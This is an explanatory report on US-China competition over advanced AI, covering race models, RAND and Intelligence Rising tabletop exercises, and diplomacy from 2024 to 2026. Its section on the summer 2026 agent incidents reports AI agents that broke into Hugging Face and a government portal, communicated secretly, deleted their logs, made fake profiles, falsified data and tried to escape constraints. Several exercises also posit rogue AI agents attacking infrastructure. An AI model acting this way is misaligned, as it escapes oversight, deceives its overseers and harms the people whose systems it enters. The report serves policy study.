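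In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when developers know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. They thought this case resembled AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers can now compare their models on many tests and follow measured trends, so they probably know too much about their position for that case to apply.

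### When knowing a rival's progress helps

The team with the highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. If state 1 leads by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 73 per cent of the time when m is 10. When m is low, the race depends mostly on luck and cutting corners improves a state's chances little, so states invest more in safety. They are much more tempted to take risks when m is so high that a tiny lead decides the race.

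Publishing both states' capabilities encourages safety if the states are far apart, because the weaker one has little to gain by gambling and the stronger one has room to take precautions, but it leads both to neglect safety if they are close. As m becomes very large, a leader facing an enmity of 0.9 chooses full safety with a lead of 0.9 or more, a safety level of 0.5 with a lead of 0.45, and only 0.1 with a lead of 0.09.

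Under secrecy, a weak state that cannot see its rival assumes it is probably behind and takes risks to catch up, even if the rival is just as weak. In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, this makes secrecy more dangerous than openness when m is below about 6, but less dangerous when m is above that.

They illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 scientists knew enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. American spending on the project reached 0.4 per cent of national output in 1944. The government went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

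Soviet rocketry provides examples of both openness and secrecy. The United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and launched its own satellite four months later. Moscow hid the size of its missile force while boasting about it, and the resulting fear of a "missile gap" led the United States to build missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead, so fear of being behind cannot be the whole explanation.

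For AGI, the model supports Kreps's proposal for limited openness only under certain conditions. If luck still matters a lot, or if one country is far ahead, publishing test results could calm the weaker side. If both believe that recursive self-improvement will soon turn a lead of a few weeks into dominance, proof that they are level could make them drop their remaining precautions. Officials cannot measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise them to be wary of hype about rapid, certain progress, because believing that a race is decisive is enough to make states take more risks. Their example was excitement about language models, and they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now that many forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner.

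### Races between unequal states

RAND's model treats the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race to superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

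When losing control would be very harmful, both states pause. When that harm is small compared with their fear of losing to the other, both race, and the temptation is strongest when they are nearly level. When the harm is between these extremes, the states may face a matching game, as in the worked example. Katzke and Futerman think the real race is a matching game.

In the model, a lead can also cause the two sides to choose differently. A frontrunner that expects to win anyway may prefer to pause, while the laggard sees its only chance to overtake and races. A comfortable American lead could therefore make it reasonable for the United States to pause without persuading China to follow. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

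Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. But the survey questions were about advanced AI in general, so the answers do not show how much of the risk a pause would remove. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

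According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is fairly weak, or only moderately hostile to its rival, waits to use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes enforce itself because, unlike a mere promise of restraint, it gives the laggard a continuing reason to comply.

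### What happens when firms are the players

These models mostly treat a state as one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide development and can always speed it up by moving resources away from safety. But private companies build the leading American systems and compete closely with one another. An American company may cut corners on safety because of a competitor in the same city, whatever the American and Chinese governments have agreed.

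In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms and say that the model may also fit states. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on the more advanced technology and disappears once both firms stop.

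If another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 4 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk has risen to match the gain in profit, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival also stops. If each firm sees at once what the other does, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that the other will respond if it stops. They still develop the technology at least as far as a firm with no serious rival would.

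If firms take very long to detect that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues. One possible equilibrium is then that neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Under certain conditions, the expected overshoot (how far they go past the point where they should stop) is at most proportional to the average detection delay, so halving the delay halves this upper bound.

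Distrust makes matters worse in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. In a simplified case where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did, low trust always leads to disaster, while high trust makes an endless race between two rational firms unlikely. With intermediate trust, they could stop immediately or race forever.

Faster monitoring can do harm at intermediate levels of trust. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so one that would have stopped unconditionally may decide to wait. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. This danger differs from the one in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where openness reveals that rivals are close in capability, because here firms learn only whether a rival has stopped. The result also depends on stopping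 being permanent, whereas a real company can resume training after a pause.

### Where the payoffs come from

Nobody has measured the value of being first to AGI or the cost of losing control of it, so modellers have to choose the payoffs or leave them as variables. An analyst can raise A to justify racing or c to justify a moratorium. The models are more useful for finding out what someone must believe to favour a policy. For instance, someone who thinks that catching up is easy and that disaster is quite likely cannot use RAND's inequality to argue that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma.

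Abraham and colleagues list ways to make their game more realistic, such as adding firms and other states, letting countries disagree about the risks, or giving the second country an advantage. They also propose separating invention from adoption, because China may care more about using AI widely than about developing the best model. If so, China's payoff from finishing second is higher than the United States', and the two governments may not be playing the same game.

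Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and invests less in safety. The safety level they choose falls by up to 45 per cent when both contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9, and neither knows its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let some states care less about a disaster than others, and find that a careful state takes more risks when racing a careless one.

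The players in these models all calculate correctly, but real leaders may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind in an experiment with human players.

### A model of resources and delays

In most of these games, states can accelerate just by deciding to. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) starts instead with what a state needs in order to accelerate. It uses system dynamics, a method for tracing how quantities such as electricity supply and trained staff affect one another over time. Arrows in the model show which quantities increase or reduce others and where these effects form feedback loops. Unlike a game, the model has no payoffs or equilibrium.

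The model starts with a cabinet of AI chips, then scales up to a data centre and a country's total computing power. Each level needs chips, electricity and water, and a country also needs skilled workers and data to train new models. When demand exceeds supply, the country invests in more capacity, but power stations, chips and trained engineers arrive after different delays. A country with plenty of chips can still stall if it lacks the electricity or cooling water to use them. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect growth to be rapid at first and then level off, unless a country can draw on foreign resources.

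In this model, a country can compete by expanding its own resources or damaging its opponent's. It might build power stations, recruit foreign engineers, or use cyberattacks and economic pressure against a rival's data centres. A game-theoretic model can show whether sabotage is worthwhile once someone has assigned it a value. If numbers were added, this model could help an analyst see which target would slow a rival most, and for how long.

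Clancy and Naugle present a diagram and expected patterns of growth, which they plan to turn into a simulation later. They leave out improvements in chip design and more efficient training methods, so the model cannot yet represent a country that catches up by using its existing chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with V3.

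## Tabletop exercises with officials and experts

Tabletop exercises are structured discussions in which people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. Researchers use them to see how real officials might cope with poor intelligence, little time and colleagues who mean different things by AGI, problems that the players in formal models don't have. RAND has run a long series of these exercises about AGI, and a group of academics has been developing a more elaborate game, Intelligence Rising, since 2018.

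### RAND's "Day After AGI" format

RAND first used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an early adaptation to computer attacks. Researchers ran a simulated crisis between Iran and the United States six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as they went.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how the AGI version works. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of a department, such as State or Commerce, but need not imitate anyone who has run it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology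 are otherwise much as they are today.

The session lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

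Smith and colleagues chose crises because they expect the US government to deal with AGI by reacting to particular incidents rather than mainly through policies it writes in advance. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

In mid-October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. By August 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* put the number of simulations in the hundreds.

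### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the exercise closest to the question of a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it.

In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The sum is nearly four times what Alibaba plans to spend on AI infrastructure over three years, and no known Chinese state programme resembles the one in the scenario. The designers therefore assumed from the start that China is racing to AGI, which is one of the main points in dispute.

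Players still had to judge whether China could do it in a year, even with a large budget. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a chance to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

In the second turn, a leading American company announces that its system has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. The players had to assess a technical claim from a company that would benefit if they believed it. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to work out, before a crisis, how it would deal with the firms that make them.

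The players disagreed about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted a faster response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. How much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI.

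The players also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding up American development. Those who stressed the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

These results show that people who hear the same briefing can recommend nearly opposite policies when they disagree about whether a lead in AGI would last. They don't show that this disagreement caused the different recommendations, since a player who already wanted to confront China may have found the argument for a first-mover advantage more convincing.

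### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Unidentified attackers have interfered with self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. A week later, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack with no human in control. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

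All four groups spent much of the first turn on who was responsible for the attack, because the answer determined what they wanted from China. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn might have lost it an essential partner in the second.

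Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared the public would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

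The groups concluded that the government could not shut down only the riskiest machines, partly because it did not know which ones were most vulnerable. Doing so would also require cooperation from the companies that make and operate them, including foreign ones. Players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, which might require help from AI companies because they employ most of the experts. Their other requests included backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel, set up with Beijing in advance, for discussing rogue AI.

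An attack by AI agents seems less speculative now than it did in spring 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The same month, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, led a tabletop exercise on cyber threats with members of two US House committees, according to its *Red Kraken*.

### Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift

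In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws. US agencies have long used such flaws to get into Chinese networks, and they begin to lose that access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but an AI outside its operators' control or a third party could also be responsible.

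RAND ran six sessions in 2025. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described their position as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power.

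China's first step in the scenario is defensive. LING MAO repairs Chinese software, which at first harms the United States only by making spying harder. That was enough for some players to consider sabotage, a clear example of the security dilemma. It also fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an advantage than to stop a rival from gaining one, although their study concerned a monopoly on AGI.

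Players complained that they knew too little about the Chinese system and about how far comparable American models had progressed. They also wanted plans for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and coordinating with allies.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. They also debated how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. The capability they most wanted was better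 surveillance to detect outbreaks early, but they also proposed monitoring the spread of such biological weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence.

### The same requests in different crises

Players in RAND's other scenarios often asked for similar things. RAND's *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Again, players could not establish who was responsible quickly enough to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* brings together 26 games about economic disruption, in which players wanted the government to evaluate advanced AI without relying on what companies reported. They also found no good way to choose between adopting AI rapidly, which could destabilise American society through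 job losses, and adopting it more slowly, which could mean losing economic and political ground to China.

European officials reached some of the same conclusions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior policymakers. The officials played cabinet members dealing with FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Their government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer. The officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they spent time debating whether the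 attacks counted as a national crisis. They wanted independent testing and thresholds agreed in advance.

The method partly explains this agreement. RAND's notetakers look for "capabilities" and "playbooks" that players say they need, and for others that the discussion implies. An exercise recorded this way will almost always produce a list of things the government lacks. The players also don't have to pay for what they request. A request for backup systems across finance, food and health care would be more informative if the group had to cut something else to fund it.

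### Intelligence Rising

In most Day After games the players all belong to one government, whereas Intelligence Rising has rival teams that can spy on each other and make and break agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams usually represent the governments of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions that it invents, such as recruiting a rival's researchers or proposing a treaty. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing how advances depend on earlier ones. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others' and may keep their own secret. A facilitator then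 decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and hard, soft and cyber power.

In the game, teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. AGI is one form it can take. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

Several patterns recurred across the games. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research. American companies tended to side with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. In some games, teams fought over Taiwan, and the resulting chip shortages slowed AI development but did not stop it. Teams struggled to reach agreements, and some signed them while secretly continuing the banned research.

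Several teams often achieved the most advanced AI on the final turn, whereas exactly one country does in RAND's prisoner's dilemma. Each team that deploys a system rolls separately to determine whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system generally leads to a bad outcome for everyone. If two teams each had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of deploying a safe system, both systems would be safe only 64 per cent of the time.

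The most alarming pattern is that a losing side sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. How often this happened is unclear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write "often" in their summary but "in quite a few games" in their detailed list, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says "sometimes". Facilitators filled in the form for recording events for only 17 of the 43 games, so the attacks would be hard to count reliably.

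The game's ending may also encourage such attacks, because players in the last turn no longer have to fear punishment for cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe teams that broke hasty agreements in the closing minutes and fought. A real leader who attacked a rival's data centres would still face retaliation afterwards.

### What the facilitators warn about

The three facilitators who ran these games also helped to design Intelligence Rising and write the paper. They acknowledge that these roles could lead them to steer the story, openly or without noticing, especially because the facilitator must decide on the spot whether a player's invented action succeeds. They also compared notes during those years, so their impressions are not independent. A fourth author, who had not facilitated any games, led the session in which they agreed on their findings.

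At least one finding follows directly from the game's rules. The paper concludes that governments constantly struggle to catch up with the effects of AI, but it also explains that the game is designed so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The games can therefore show how players cope with slow government, but they are not evidence that real governments will be slow.

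The players also differed from typical officials. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that community already worry about catastrophic AI risks. Twenty-one games were held in Britain, seven in the United States and eight fully online, with none listed in China.

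Players usually treated the Chinese government and a Chinese company as a single actor, although the rules put them on separate teams. This may be realistic, or it may only reflect how Western players imagine China. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other, so there is little reason to expect them to portray the Chinese leadership more accurately.

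Running the games also changed the facilitators' opinions. They became much more worried about war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese "win" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now consider guarantees of autonomy for democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome. The three facilitators have thought hard about the subject, but the games are not independent evidence for their judgement.

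### Breakwater

RAND has started to study attacks on AI programmes with its own game, Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) sets out three questions: under what conditions a country would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect its willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

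These are close to the questions that Burdette and Demelash answered by analysing scenarios. A game could test whether people who have to make the decision hold the combination of beliefs that makes an attack attractive. RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater cannot yet confirm or refute the view that a preventive attack is unlikely. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier RAND game on the broader question of how national leaders bring AGI into their societies and how this affects relations between states.

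### How strong the evidence is

The groups in these exercises vary a great deal, even within one scenario. These were the players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
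| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, but only one of the 12 people in the third had. Views attributed to "participants" may therefore be those of former deputy secretaries or of junior researchers.

RAND invited officials from offices that dealt with AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom other invitees had recommended. Officials who consider AGI a fantasy were probably less likely to come, so the players may have taken the crises more seriously than a real cabinet would.

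The number of participants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Players in a room influence each other, and one persuasive former official can change a whole discussion, so the 119 participants in Viral Uplift are closer to ten independent observations than to 119. If, for example, three of six groups recommended sabotage, the true share among all similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent, even if the six were a random sample.

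RAND's reports are not fully independent of each other. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and the report on economic disruption each cover 26 games. Both include the Business and Civil Society scenario over overlapping periods, so some sessions probably count towards both totals.

Another weakness is that the designers write the second turn in advance, so a group that recommends sabotage in the first turn of Cyber Surprise never learns whether it would have worked or how China would have responded. Players also risk nothing. Their willingness to escalate is a reason to worry about how officials might talk in the first hours of a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence of what a president would order.

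There is no control condition. To find out whether rapid identification of an attacker prevents escalation, researchers could reliably tell a randomly chosen half of the groups who attacked and leave the others to guess. Smith and colleagues propose something similar for later runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. The team made small changes to the scenario and the options during the four runs reported so far, so those runs were not exact repeats.

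RAND designs the crisis, takes the notes and decides which points matter. The peer reviewers for Robot Insurgency also worked at RAND. Other researchers could check the summaries if RAND released anonymised transcripts or asked players to record their recommendations privately before the discussion. Private answers would also show how much the discussion changed players' minds.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* adds 17 games, held in Europe or using European scenarios, to the American evidence. Participants on both sides of the Atlantic seem to want independent testing of AI. But the findings about confronting or cooperating with China come mainly from people playing American officials, and a Chinese group given the same facts might see the first move differently.

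### What exercises are good for

A tabletop exercise can uncover a problem even if it cannot show how common the problem is. For example, a single session can reveal that experienced officials do not know who has the authority to shut down a fleet of infected robots, and someone can then check whether anyone does. Exercises can also reveal that officials who agree on a policy mean different things by AGI, which is easier to sort out before a crisis than during one.

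In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and a shortage of American factories that could make protective equipment. The government had not fixed either problem when Covid-19 reached the United States a few months later, and both recurred even though the virus was different.

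## What governments did between 2024 and 2026

While researchers ran exercises with hypothetical crises, officials in Washington and Beijing were making real decisions about advanced AI. Those decisions give some direct evidence of how rivals behave when they think powerful AI may be near, but the record covers less than three years and only two countries, and both governments kept many of their reasons private.

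### Geneva and the nuclear agreement

At a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI and authorised official talks. American officials hoped for a channel that both governments could use in an emergency. A large US delegation went to Geneva for the talks in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

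Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that Chinese officials took AGI less seriously than the Americans did, so the danger of losing control seemed abstract to them. These problems need different remedies, because evidence of danger could persuade an official who finds runaway AI far-fetched but would do little to reassure one who thinks the Americans want to hold China back.

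Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI, in Peru on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed itself to this in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and Chinese leaders presumably did not want to hand the decision to a machine. The agreement therefore required neither side to give up much, which helps explain how they reached it six months after the Geneva talks.

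The agreement had no way to verify compliance and left both countries free to use AI for related tasks, such as analysing signs of an incoming attack, where a false alarm could mislead the people making the decision. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on anything to do with AI.

### A call to race and a committee to study

Three days later, however, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a race to AGI. The first recommendation in its annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project priority for scarce supplies.

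The commission wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. This goal assumes that China was competing for AGI and that being first would bring a large and lasting benefit. The commission offered little direct evidence of a Chinese state programme to build AGI.

Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But the mission uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and building AGI is not its stated purpose.

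The following month, Congress used the defence authorisation act to require the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, what adversaries are doing to reach AGI, and how people could keep the ability to override such systems.

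Congress evidently thought AGI plausible enough to plan for, but it did not commit the country to a race. This is a sensible response to deep uncertainty. But the committee's report is not due until January 2027, which leaves little time to act on it if the shortest forecasts are right.

The new administration also let the talks with China lapse. Sullivan said he had urged Trump's team to continue them, but that it preferred a laissez-faire approach and showed little interest. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win by accelerating.

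### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

Washington's attitude began to change in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but restricted access to it. Officials and companies saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. A senior US official said the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China on other subjects, though its form was still undecided.

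Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top laboratories were already complaining that they lacked compute. Mythos made AI look more dangerous and China look further behind, and either could have made Chinese officials more willing to talk.

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing, but The Straits Times reports that they did not formalise it. Progress over the next four months was slow. Trump accused China of encouraging American opposition to data centres, and his advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate with Beijing.

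### The agent incidents of the summer

In July about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had found a way to communicate secretly, and they edited and deleted their activity logs. OpenAI did not know they had escaped until Hugging Face alerted it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. In another incident, Anthropic's agents set up fake profiles to deceive people. In the week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents concealing what they had done, falsifying data or trying to escape constraints.

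Runaway AI was still a forecast at the time of the Geneva talks, but by September officials could discuss agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, including in a foreign country, without being ordered to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said China was watching the incidents very closely. Over the summer, the Trump administration had moved towards supporting a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, similar to a process China already had.

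The incidents may not have convinced Chinese officials that China shared the danger. American companies had built the agents, so the officials could also take the incidents as evidence for their claim that the United States was responsible for the most dangerous advances.

### The September agreement

The United States and China held their promised AI dialogue in New York on 20 September. A few days before the Washington summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had thought it "entirely unlikely" that the dialogue would meet before Xi arrived. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade negotiations, led the talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system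 for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Earlier, in Geneva, the Americans had been the ones to raise the danger of losing control.

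The White House said the two governments agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They would also continue their dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

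The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But on 28 September, four days after they met, the Chinese foreign ministry still called the talks a dialogue on AI and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the term does not show that the talks were about machines more capable than people.

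### What both governments refused

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that regulation would give up ground to China, and called the growing fear of AI a "hoax". The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the American debate over AI safety by accusing Washington of fearmongering. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article, reported that both Trump and Xi had rebuffed the American technology industry's calls for a slowdown.

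Each side claimed that the warnings helped the other. Trump wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, while the China Daily described the warnings as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei, who made the best-known call for a slowdown, also assumed that America should stay ahead, because he believed a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

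These refusals do not prove that either government thought AI was safe. Top US officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Even a government that feared a disaster might refuse if it could not check whether its rival had slowed down. In the matching game, too, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side is very likely to show it.

Trump chose voluntary rules at home. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so it relies on the companies to police themselves even when a safeguard would put them behind a competitor.

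### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent set out the American position on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the two countries would keep competing for AI supremacy but cooperate to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can share testing methods without sharing the results, so an exchange need not reveal how capable each side's models are.

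The competition continued in the week of the summit. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised closed, exclusive groups and said AI belonged to all humanity, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

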